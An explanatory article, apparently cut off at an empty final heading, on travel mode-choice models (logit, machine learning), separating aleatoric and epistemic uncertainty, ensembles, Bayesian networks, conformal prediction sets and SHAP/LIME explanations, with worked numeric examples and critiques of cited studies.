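# Combining Explanations and Uncertainty Estimates for Users of Predictive Choice Models

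## Choice models, their users and the two kinds of uncertainty

A choice model gives the probability that a person picks each option in a set, such as car, bus or train for the trip to work. It uses what an analyst has recorded about the person (age, income, household car ownership) and the options (travel time and cost). Planners use the results in demand forecasts and policy appraisals, according to *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026). The tfresource *Introduction* to the subject lists models used outside transport planning to predict which brand a shopper buys, where a household lives and which airline a passenger flies with.

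Anyone who acts on such a prediction has reason to ask why the model gave it and how far to rely on it. Explanation methods address the first question and uncertainty estimates the second. Both are hard to understand without knowing where the probabilities come from.

### From utilities to probabilities

The standard theory is largely the work of the economist Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper to the prize, gives the set-up. Each person faces a finite set of options and takes the one with the highest utility, a score for how attractive the option is to that person. The utility of option $i$ has two parts:

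$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The analyst can compute $V_i$ from the recorded data, so it is the same for people with the same recorded data. The term $\varepsilon_i$ stands for whatever else matters to this person. The analyst does not observe it, and so can only state a probability for each choice.

Getting numbers out of this requires an assumption about $\varepsilon$. The usual one is that every $\varepsilon$ is an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution, a curve close to the normal one that happens to give a tidy formula. The result is the multinomial logit:

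$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(V_j)}$$

tfresource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter of Koppelman and Bhat's *A Self-Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, written for the US Federal Transit Administration, describes two properties of the formula. First, adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only differences between utilities count. A constant for one option is therefore always measured relative to the other options. Second, the effect of a given gain in utility depends heavily on the starting utility. In one of the chapter's examples, raising the utility of driving alone from −1.5 to 0 lifts its probability from 0.21 to 0.55, but raising it from 1.5 to 3 adds only 12 percentage points, because the probability is already 0.84.

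### One trip, three options

Suppose an analyst has estimated a logit model with coefficients of −0.05 per minute of travel time and −0.25 per euro of cost, and a constant of 0.5 for car. A traveller can drive, take the bus or take the train.

| Option | Time | Cost | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 min | €6 | 0.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.39 |
| Bus | 45 min | €2 | −2.25 − 0.5 = −2.75 | 0.064 | 0.305 |
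| Train | 35 min | €4 | −1.75 − 1.0 = −2.75 | 0.064 | 0.305 |

The car has the highest probability of the three options, even though it scores worst on time and cost together, at −3.0 against −2.75 for each of the others. Its constant of 0.5, which covers everything about driving that the analyst did not measure, puts it ahead. Without the constant, the car's probability would be 0.28.

Suppose the software reports only the most likely option, "car". This leaves out the 61% chance that the traveller does something else. For 1,000 travellers with these same data, the model implies about 390 drivers, 305 bus passengers and 305 train passengers, but counting only each traveller's most likely option gives 1,000 drivers and no bus or train passengers.

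Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, criticise the common machine learning practice of scoring a model by how often its top option matches the actual choice. They repeat an example from the econometrician Kenneth Train, in which a prediction of 99% to 1% gets the same score as one of 51% to 49%. Options that few people choose may also disappear from the forecast.

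### Why machine learning competes with the logit

In a logit model, the analyst decides beforehand which variables enter the utility and in what form. If the analyst guesses badly, the predictions are poor. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees learns the form from the data instead. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the first of four reasons for the growing interest in machine learning. The other three are that machine-learning models often fit better, handle very large or continuous streams of data well, and can use text and images.

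In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) ran 105 models on three travel surveys at several sample sizes. The logit and its close relatives came within three to four percentage points of the accuracy of the best machine-learning models. Accuracy depended far more on the data than on the model, differing by about 20 points between surveys.

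That benchmark used the top-option score because many of the 105 models do not produce probabilities. Muñoz and colleagues compared eight models on the probabilities themselves, using the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the options people chose. Machine learning was competitive but not consistently better. On new data from a Swiss survey about train, car and a proposed high-speed line, the best machine-learning model improved on the plain logit by about 14%. On choices between Covid vaccines, the best gain was 3%. On tracked trips in West Yorkshire, a modified logit scored highest.

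Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, keep preference parameters in the model and use machine learning to estimate how those parameters vary from person to person. Other researchers have tried large language models. The literature review in *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* includes a 2026 attempt to make a language model's travel choices more like a person's by giving it a persona based on the traveller's characteristics.

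With a neural network, the user loses the short list of coefficients. Anyone can redo the arithmetic in the table above to see why car came first, but this is not possible with a few thousand network weights. According to *DeepLogit* (2025), this lack of clarity limits the use of such models among transport stakeholders and policymakers. The common remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a prediction produced after training by a separate method, such as SHAP or LIME, that leaves the model unchanged. Because the explanation comes from outside the model, it can misrepresent how the model made the prediction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model relied on.

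An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about how people choose. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) explains that a variable may get a large share of the credit for a prediction merely because it is correlated with other variables in the data. For example, if car owners in a sample mostly live far from a station, a model may rely heavily on car ownership, and an explanation that reports this is faithful. Yet taking away a traveller's car might not change their choice in the way the model implies.

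### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 0.39 for car mostly reflects influences on the choice that the data don't record, rather than a weakness that a better model would fix by pushing the figure towards 1. tfresource's *Utility-based Choice Theory* gives the example of a commuter whose choice depends on whether family is visiting, or whether someone else in the household has a special travel need that day. No survey records all of that. Two people with identical rows in the data can therefore choose differently, each for good reason, and a model based only on those rows should spread its probability across the options.

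Researchers have long disagreed about what the spread of probabilities across options means. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychologists who first formulated such models considered individual choice inherently probabilistic. McFadden's approach treats the choice as determined and attributes the spread to the analyst's lack of information. The formula is the same under both interpretations, and the difference matters little to someone using the forecast.

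The vaccine data show that the spread can persist whichever model is used. Respondents chose among two free vaccines, two paid ones and no vaccine. On new data, all eight models, from the plain logit to the most flexible machine learning model, gave the option actually chosen an average probability of 0.33 or 0.34. The same eight types of model reached 0.81 to 0.86 on the West Yorkshire trips. Muñoz and colleagues report a predictive threshold in the vaccine case "regardless of model complexity". The spread is probably not a defect of the logit, because the other models did not remove it.

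This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because people with the same recorded data choose differently. Surveying ten times as many people with the same questionnaire would not reduce it, but adding a new question might. In that sense, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the analyst chose to record.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. In the example, it is in the coefficients. The analyst estimated a coefficient of −0.25 per euro from a sample, but another sample might have given −0.20 or −0.30. The probability of choosing the car is 0.43 with −0.20 and 0.36 with −0.30. The traveller and fares are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the analyst's limited knowledge of the coefficient.

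Epistemic uncertainty also grows when a model is applied to cases unlike those it was fitted on. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Combine and conquer*, fitted four models on the middle 60% of trips by distance, which for their Yorkshire data meant trips of roughly 2 to 12 kilometres, and then applied them to trips of up to 106 kilometres. Within the fitted range, the two machine-learning models beat the two behavioural ones at every distance in the estimation data. Outside that range, there was no simple rule about which family to trust. For the shortest trips in a second dataset, from London, the behavioural models had a clear advantage, while for the longest trips machine learning performed comparatively well. Users cannot tell from a prediction alone whether the model is extrapolating, because a probability of 0.39 looks the same for a 5-kilometre trip as for a 100-kilometre one.

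Even with the same data, results can vary between training runs and between analysts. Hess and van Cranenburgh trained their neural network 100 times with the same settings and averaged the results, because runs can differ slightly. Nova, van Cranenburgh and Hess (2025) warn in *Understanding the decision-making process of choice modellers* that the many decisions involved in building a choice model, and differences in how analysts work, can lead to substantially different results.

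A model's stated probabilities deserve belief only if they are calibrated, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 39% of the trips to which it assigns a car probability of 0.39 are car trips. This requirement is not very demanding, because a model that gave every traveller the citywide shares would meet it. Matching the citywide shares overall is easier still. A logit with a full set of constants does so automatically on the data used to estimate it, but it can still overstate car use in one district and understate it in another.

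### Who is asking, and what they need to know

The analyst who builds or checks the model decides whether to accept it, change it or collect more data. When analysts ask "why?", they want to know what the model relied on and whether that makes sense. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine for traditional models, in which the analyst checks the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients and revises the model, often several times, before anyone uses it. A positive coefficient on cost, for example, would lead most analysts to recheck the data. An explanation of a neural network has to support the same kind of check, so the analyst needs it above all to be faithful to the model, even when it shows that the model relied on something it shouldn't have. When analysts ask "how sure?", they want to know whether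 another sample, specification or training run would have given the same result. This is epistemic uncertainty, which only the analyst can do something about.

Planners and firms use predicted shares to decide how many buses to run or how much stock to order. McFadden's best-known test of his method was a prediction of this kind. In Access Magazine he recalled looking for an "acid test" and settling on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, which was still under construction. According to Econlib, the official forecast was that 15% of travellers would use BART, McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

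As a group grows, individual differences cancel out in its share of drivers, but an error in the cost coefficient does not. If 1,000 travellers like the one in the example choose independently, the expected number of drivers is 391, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the share will almost certainly be within five percentage points of 39%. With 100,000 travellers, it will almost certainly be within half a point. But if the true coefficient is −0.20, the expected share is 43% however many people travel. A planner who sees only the 61% chance that any one traveller does not drive therefore can't judge how far off the forecast share might be.

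Planners who ask why a model made a prediction usually want to know what would happen if they changed something. In the example, cutting the bus fare by €1 raises the bus share from 30.5% to 36%, provided the cost coefficient measures how a change in fares affects people's choices. Aboutaleb and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Susan Athey to show how a model that predicts well can be wrong about the effect of a change. Hotels charge more in high season, when they are also full. A model trained on prices and occupancy will predict occupancy well, but it will also wrongly imply that taxing rooms would raise occupancy. A faithful explanation of that model would report that high prices raise predicted occupancy. An analyst could spot the problem from that explanation, but it would mislead a planner who took it as advice.

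The third user is the traveller whose app suggests a mode, or the customer who receives an offer. They decide only about their own case, so nothing averages out across cases. When they ask "how sure?", the answer depends largely on the spread of the probabilities, and with 0.39 against 0.305 and 0.305, the model barely separates the options. They also know things the analyst did not, such as the visiting family, so when they ask "why?", they want to know which facts about them and this trip led to the prediction, and whether any of those facts is wrong or out of date.

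Predicting what a person will choose is also different from advising them. A high probability for car means that people with similar data tend to drive, which is a poor reason for this person to drive. Advice has to be based on what the person wants, and some researchers try to learn individual preferences for that purpose. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) compares four models for this task in simulations. It leaves for future work testing on a real person's choices and finding out whether showing people how the model works would change what they decide.

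## Attaching uncertainty to a predicted choice

A probability of 0.39 for car combines the two kinds of uncertainty without showing how much comes from each. Analysts have three main ways to learn more about the uncertainty. They can train several models and compare their predictions (an ensemble), or put a probability distribution over the weights of one network (a Bayesian neural network). They can also keep the model unchanged and use data from people it has not seen to measure how long a list of options must be to include the right one 90% of the time (conformal prediction).

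### Ensembles and the entropy split

The benchmark in *probly* (2026) builds an ensemble of neural networks in the usual way. It trains ten copies of the same network, each from different random starting weights and with the training data in different random batches, and averages their probabilities. A random forest is already an ensemble, because it consists of many decision trees. The members' predictions are similar where the data strongly constrain the answer but can differ where data are sparse, so the spread between them serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

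Entropy turns the spread into a number. For a set of probabilities $p$, it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in units called bits. Entropy is 0 when one option has probability 1, and it is highest when all options are equally likely, at 1 bit for two options and 1.58 bits for three. For $K$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average prediction $\bar p$, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the standard split:

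$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual ensemble members' predictions. The epistemic part is the rest of the total uncertainty, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Zhu and colleagues use the epistemic part to decide when to withhold an explanation.

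Take two ensembles of two members each, for a traveller choosing between car and bus.

| Members' probabilities for car | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Two ensemble members can average 0.5 because both predict 0.5, or because one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. A user who sees only the mean cannot distinguish these cases. If both members predict 0.5, more data of the same kind would probably change nothing. If they predict 0.9 and 0.1, at least one is far from the true probability, and data on more travellers like this one should show which.

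Even when epistemic uncertainty is a tiny part of the total, it can matter a great deal to a planner. An ensemble of three versions of the example logit, with the cost coefficients of −0.20, −0.25 and −0.30 from the previous section, has a total uncertainty of 1.57 bits. Only about 0.003 bits of this is epistemic, yet the forecast share of drivers ranges from 36% to 43% across the three models. A planner should therefore ask for the range of forecast shares rather than the entropy split, which is more useful to people who care about individual predictions.

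*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) also criticizes the split, arguing that the epistemic term measures how much the members' predictions differ rather than a lack of knowledge. Ten networks with the same design and training data may all make the same mistake, and the epistemic term will then be close to zero.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) analyses a further problem with small ensembles. With $N$ members, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are mathematically impossible once the aleatoric part falls below $1/N$ bits. For the most confident predictions, the aleatoric part has to be the larger of the two, however little data the model had. In the paper's image classification experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for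 the largest networks, and adding members raised it again. With ten members the limit is 0.1 bits, so in mode choice it should affect only near-certain predictions, such as a 99% chance of driving.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division a modelling convention because it depends on the type of model and the recorded variables.

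### Bayesian networks and dropout

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights, which starts as an assumption (the prior) and which the data $D$ then narrow (the posterior). To predict a choice $y$ from inputs $x$, it averages over all possible weights $w$, counting each setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

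$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

With little data, many settings of the weights remain plausible, and their predictions differ. As data accumulate, the posterior distribution over the weights narrows and epistemic uncertainty shrinks. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the posterior is intractable for all but the simplest networks, so in practice everyone approximates it. One common approximation doubles the number of parameters to learn.

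Dropout takes much less computation than training an ensemble. It began as a training technique, in which the software switches off a random share of the neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Analysts normally turn dropout off before making predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving it on approximates a Bayesian neural network. Each pass then uses a different random subset of neurons and gives slightly different probabilities, so 100 passes through one trained network work like an ensemble of 100 networks.

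A drawback of dropout is that the analyst's choice of dropout rate partly determines the uncertainty estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) explains that the passes barely differ if the rate is too low, and the predictions get worse if it is too high. That study uses a variant in which the network learns the rate during training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) adds that dropout often understates epistemic uncertainty because it can represent only a crude family of distributions.

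### From Beijing students to New York commuters

A few earlier mode-choice studies had used Bayesian neural networks to improve accuracy. Zheng, Fang and Zhao (2024), in *Incorporating uncertainty quantification into travel mode choice modeling*, used one to report how uncertain each prediction was. Their network takes the time and cost of each option as inputs and has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, with dropout rates of 25% and 50%. It runs many passes with dropout on, averages the outputs and reports the entropy of the average as the measure of uncertainty.

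The first test used four invented datasets of 10,000 trips to a single destination, with simulated travellers choosing between bike, subway and car. The datasets differed in how diverse their trips were. In a more diverse dataset, the network was more likely to be given trips unlike those it had trained on. The network started with 60 training trips and received 60 more at a time. With equal amounts of training data, the reported uncertainty was higher for the more diverse datasets, and it fell in all four as training data was added.

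Zheng and colleagues then used this number to decide which survey questions to ask next. Their proposal starts with a bank of possible questions, each about one trip. The analyst asks a random few, trains the network on the answers and computes the uncertainty for every question in the bank. The analyst then draws questions for the next questionnaire with probability proportional to their uncertainty, and repeats the cycle until accuracy stops improving or the money runs out.

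Zheng and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation, using 7,367 answers they had already collected from students at a Beijing university about trips to 19 destinations by six modes. They hid the answers and released them ten at a time, favouring destinations with high average uncertainty. The network needed 548 answers to reach 78.4% accuracy, against 808 when the extra answers were chosen at random, and 188 against 218 to reach 76%. Across the five accuracy levels they report, the saving over simple random sampling is between 14% and 32%. They claim "20% to 50% fewer" in the abstract, apparently because they treated the extra answers that random sampling needed (16% to 47% more) as the saving. No one in the study has yet received a questionnaire written this way.

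The network's uncertainty score is also a problem because it is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as epistemic. By this measure, both ensembles in the table above score 1 bit. This probably did little harm on their synthetic data. In a second synthetic experiment, the network reached 98% accuracy, so the inputs almost determined the choice and nearly all the uncertainty came from lack of data. Among the real students, accuracy peaked at around 78%. A destination might score high there because students with the same recorded data travel differently, and further questions about it would do little to improve the network's predictions. Choosing questions by epistemic uncertainty alone might further reduce the number of answers needed, but the study did not test this.

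Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, approximate the posterior by adding random noise to every training step, which keeps the weights moving among settings that fit the data about equally well. Copies of the weights saved during training serve as the ensemble. The utility in their model is a logit-style sum plus neural-network terms, and they train the sum first, so the model stays near a logit when data are scarce. On 3,277 commuting trips in New York, their model was about as accurate as a plain network with the same Bayesian treatment (78.2% against 78.7%).

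Villarraga and Daziano's simulations show that a model can give narrow uncertainty bands around a wrong estimate. They generated 100 datasets from a known, partly curved utility function and fitted several models. The bands of their own model contained the true curve and narrowed with more data. A plain logit produced very narrow bands that missed the curve, because they covered only uncertainty about the coefficients and relied on the false assumption that utility was a linear function of the inputs. Any ensemble or Bayesian network has some version of this weakness, since it includes only models of the kind the analyst chose to train. Villarraga and Daziano mainly wanted intervals on quantities such as the value of time, and they leave separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty to later work.

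### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction starts from the errors a model makes on people outside its training data. It works with any model that outputs probabilities, including one that someone else trained, and produces a prediction set, which is a list of options meant to contain the true choice at a stated rate. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) describes the standard procedure. With the simplest common score, the steps are as follows.

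1. Keep some people out of the training data. These $n$ people are the calibration set.
2. For each of them, take the probability the model gave to the option they actually chose and subtract it from 1. A driver for whom the model put car at 0.8 scores 0.2, and a driver for whom it put car at 0.1 scores 0.9.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in place $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user accepts (0.1 for 90% coverage) and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
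4. For a new person, include every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

Step 3 works because, if the new person comes from the same population as the calibration people, their score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ places in the order. The chance that it falls at or below place $k$ is therefore $k/(n+1)$. With 100 calibration people and a 90% target, the formula gives 90.9. Place 91 gives 90.1% coverage, while place 90 would give 89.1%, so rounding up is necessary to guarantee the target.

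Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.72, which means a probability cut-off of 0.28. The traveller in the running example has probabilities of 0.39 for car and 0.305 each for bus and train, so the prediction set includes all three modes. With a cut-off of 0.35, the set would contain only car, even though the traveller has a 61% chance of taking the bus or train. With a cut-off of 0.40, the set would be empty. A user who sees a short set without the probabilities therefore has only weak evidence that the prediction is confident.

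A single cut-off for all options can meet the overall coverage target while failing people who choose a rare option. If 5% of a sample walk to work, prediction sets that never include walking still reach 90% coverage as long as they cover about 95% of everyone else. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports this kind of failure in the computerised search for new drugs and fixes it by computing a separate cut-off for each class, using only that class's calibration cases, so that the guarantee holds within every class.

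Separate thresholds for each class need more data. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the minimum for each class as $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. A class with fewer cases goes into every prediction set. Even above the minimum, a small class's coverage depends heavily on which calibration cases were drawn. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) calculates that with 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, a class has about an 11% chance of real coverage below 80%.

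### Conformal sets for Italian employees

Bohlouli, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Mode-Choice Models with Conformal Prediction*, present what they believe is the first use of the class-wise method for mode choice. They used a 2024 survey of 7,952 employees in Italy, at 41 companies and 177 offices. The employees commute by car, public transport, motorbike or bicycle, on foot, or by a combination of modes. The researchers used 60% of the data to train and tune three tree-based models, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The best model, XGBoost, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. It predicted the right mode for 89.7% of the test group.

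They then applied the steps above with one threshold per mode and a target of 90%. The sets contained the true mode for 90.9% of the test group and had an average of 1.10 modes. At a target of 99%, the average set contained almost all six modes, so the user learned nothing from it.

The jump in average set size from 1.10 to nearly six comes from the cases in each mode that were hardest to predict. The calibration group should have held about as many cyclists and walkers as the test group, which had 84 and 79. With so few cases, the standard rule at 99% would put both modes in every set. The paper's formula rounds the cut-off's rank down instead of up, so the cut-off for each of these modes is the lowest probability the model gave that mode for anyone in the calibration group who chose it. Car and public transport have several hundred cases each, and their cut-offs leave out only about the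 1% that the model predicted worst. Since the average set contained almost all six modes, most of the cut-offs must have been very low.

Most of the coverage reported for the 90% target comes from XGBoost's accuracy. With 89.7% accuracy, the model already covers 89.7% of people with exactly one label each. The conformal step raised coverage by 1.2 percentage points and lengthened the average list by a tenth of a label. It can also spread coverage more fairly across modes and identify the people for whom one label is not enough.

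Bohlouli and colleagues give a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion measured on a limited sample, for each mode's coverage. Their published intervals for motorbike (0.84 to 0.94) and bicycle (0.87 to 0.97) do not match the paper's formula, so the intervals below are recomputed from the published coverage and sample sizes.

| Mode | Test cases | Coverage | 95% interval | Contains 0.90? |
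|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 562 | 0.915 | 0.89–0.94 | yes |
| Public transport | 564 | 0.886 | 0.86–0.91 | yes |
| Combination | 151 | 0.927 | 0.87–0.96 | yes |
| Motorbike | 150 | 0.940 | 0.89–0.97 | yes |
| Bicycle | 84 | 0.900 | 0.82–0.95 | yes |
| Walking | 79 | 0.987 | 0.93–1.00 | no, all above |

Coverage for public transport falls short of the 90% target. Bohlouli and colleagues accept the figure because it lies within its own interval, but an interval built around the observed coverage always contains it, even at 60%. The shortfall is consistent with chance because the interval for public transport also contains 90%. So do four of the other five intervals, and the one for walking lies entirely above 90%. The abstract's statement that the sets contain the true mode at least 90% of the time within every mode is still wrong for this test group.

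Rounding down where the standard guarantee rounds up makes little difference at the 90% target. With around 560 calibration cases for public transport, it lowers the guaranteed coverage from just over 90% to about 89.9%, which is far too small a drop to explain coverage of 88.6%.

The inputs raise a more serious doubt. The survey questions that the paper lists as features include "why this mode", which modes the person has available, satisfaction with the current mode, monthly parking cost and yearly spending on public transport. Someone who gives a reason for cycling has more or less said that they cycle. If XGBoost received these answers, part of its 89.7% came from answers that are consequences of the choice, and Bohlouli and colleagues report no run without them. *Promoting Sustainable Mobility* (Afsari, Varghese and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same university, reports 83.7% for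 a plain logit and 86.6% for a neural network on a smaller survey of employees in Rome. That survey also had attitude and behaviour questions among its inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how much such answers help.

Leaked answers would make the sets smaller than a planner could get in a real forecast, where no one has yet chosen a mode and so no one can be asked why they chose it. The coverage guarantee would still hold, because the calibration data contain the same leak.

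Bohlouli and colleagues suggest treating one-label sets as high-confidence forecasts and using larger sets to find people worth a follow-up survey or an incentive. If a set contains both car and public transport, they write, the person may be open to switching. They rightly call this reading speculative. Both modes can clear their cut-offs because similar people split between the two, each firmly attached to their own, or because the training data included few people like this one. The survey recorded no changes, so it can't show whether a particular driver would take the train for a discount. A planner could test this by offering the discount to a random half of the people with two-label sets and a random half of those with only car in the set, then comparing how many switch.

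The later paper *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) extends the method from modes to routes. A navigation system proposes one route, but the driver may take another. The aim is to produce a set of plausible routes that contains the one driven with a chosen probability.

### What 90% coverage promises

The guarantee is that if an analyst calibrates the prediction sets and applies them to many travellers from the same population, about 90% or more of the sets will contain the true choice. This figure is an average over possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that coverage with any one calibration set will be somewhat above or below the target, and that a larger calibration set narrows the gap.

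The coverage guarantee does not apply to an individual traveller's trip on a given day. Suppose 800 of 1,000 travellers live in the city and 200 in the countryside. If the prediction sets include the actual choices of 780 city residents and 120 rural residents, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% in the countryside. A rural traveller who reads "90%" as the chance that the set includes their own choice would be badly misled. An analyst can compute separate thresholds for city and countryside, just as for modes, but there will always be smaller groups without their own threshold, down to the individual traveller.

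Class-wise coverage means that among people who cycle, about 90% get a set that includes bicycle. It is easy to misread this as meaning that a person whose set includes bicycle has a 90% chance of cycling, or that one-label sets are right 90% of the time. In the Italian study, two-label sets presumably contained the true mode more often than one-label sets did, and an empty set never contains it.

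*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set also gives no measure of which of its options are more credible. For the example traveller, "car, bus or train" is less informative than the probabilities 0.39, 0.305 and 0.305. A planner also can't add up sets to get the number of drivers. It makes sense to show the set alongside the probabilities, as a check on them, and to get the uncertainty of a forecast share from an ensemble or a Bayesian model.

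The guarantee depends on the new travellers resembling the calibration group. Planners often want forecasts for situations where that resemblance fails, such as a new fare, a new line or trips much longer than any in the survey. An ensemble may at least show a wider spread in such cases, while the conformal threshold stays at the value set using the old data. If the option is new, there are no observed choices of it to calibrate on. For example, surveys taken before BART opened could not include anyone who rode it to work.

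## Explaining a predicted choice

Uncertainty estimates can show a user that the predicted probability of 0.39 for car is unreliable, or that bus and train are still likely, but they don't explain why the model predicted 0.39. Post-hoc methods try to explain this, although some newer choice models don't need them. The post-hoc methods measure different things, and they can give travel time opposite signs for the same trip, as the running example shows.

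### SHAP

To explain a prediction, SHAP needs the trained model, the case in question and some reference data. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for this case and its output for the reference. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, give the formula for $d$ inputs:

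$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(\pi^{<i}\cup\{i\}) - v(\pi^{<i})\right]$$

The sum runs over all $d!$ orders $\pi$ in which the inputs could change from their reference values to their actual ones. The set $\pi^{<i}$ contains the inputs that come before input $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the change in output when the inputs in a set change. The attribution $\phi_i$ is the average change in output when input $i$ changes, and the attributions add up to the whole gap.

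The reference car trip takes 40 minutes and costs €5, while the bus and train stay as they are. The car's utility is then 0.5 − 2 − 1.25 = −2.75, the same as that of the bus and the train, so each mode starts with a probability of 0.333. The actual car trip takes 30 minutes and costs €6. The two inputs can be changed from their reference values to their actual values in two orders, either time first or cost first.

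| Order | Start | After first change | After second change | Step for time | Step for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, then cost | 0.333 | 0.452 | 0.391 | +0.119 | −0.061 |
| Cost, then time | 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.391 | +0.111 | −0.053 |
| Average | | | | +0.115 | −0.057 |

The user typically sees a bar for each input. On the probability scale, time contributes +0.115 and cost −0.057, which together raise the probability from 0.333 to 0.391. On the utility scale, time contributes +0.50 and cost −0.25, which together raise the utility from −2.75 to −2.50.

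The order makes no difference on the utility scale, because utility is a plain sum. On the probability scale, the effect of a gain in utility depends on the starting point. The same half-unit gain raises the car's probability by 0.119 when it starts at 0.333 and by 0.111 when it starts at 0.280. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining log-odds, because the inputs of a logistic regression add up on that scale but not on the probability scale. Planners may still find percentage points easier to use.

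The user has to know which scale the analyst picked. Someone who mistook the +0.50 for a change in probability would think the shorter travel time raised the probability of driving by 50 percentage points, when it raised it by about 11. The utility scale also leaves out the effect of competing alternatives. A train ticket that is €1 cheaper doesn't change the car's utility, but it lowers the car's probability from 0.391 to 0.360.

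The attributions also depend on the reference trip. Against a reference trip of 25 minutes, time would contribute −0.25 to utility instead of +0.50. The car's constant has an attribution of zero because the reference trip is also by car, even though the constant puts the car ahead of the bus and train. The attributions therefore explain why driving is more likely on this trip than on the reference trip, but not why the car is the most likely choice.

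With many inputs, the full formula takes too long to compute, because the number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input. A version called Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of these sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used it on models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea. For each shipment, they sampled 400 sets of the 47 inputs and filled in the missing inputs from 25 reference shipments, which took 10,000 model runs. Weißhaar (2023), in *Uncovering taste heterogeneity and non-linearity for urban mode choice using SHAP*, explains that for models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP follows the branches and is much faster.

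### LIME

LIME also needs a model and a case, but it measures how the model's output changes for similar cases. In Balfaqih and Arief's version, the software makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of a shipment and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and shows the user the coefficients.

For the car trip in the example, a very narrow neighbourhood would give slopes of about −0.012 per minute and −0.06 per euro, so an extra minute would lower the car's predicted probability by a little over one percentage point and an extra euro by about six. The analyst chooses the neighbourhood's width, and a wider one would average the slope over trips that differ more from this one.

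SHAP gives travel time a positive number because the trip is shorter than the reference, and LIME gives it a negative one because making the trip longer would lower the probability. Both are correct. Balfaqih and Arief found the same conflict in a real air shipment of test kits to Nigeria. For most of their six models, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive contribution and LIME gave it a negative coefficient. They warn that someone reading the two charts side by side could easily draw opposite conclusions.

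### Heat maps and prototypes

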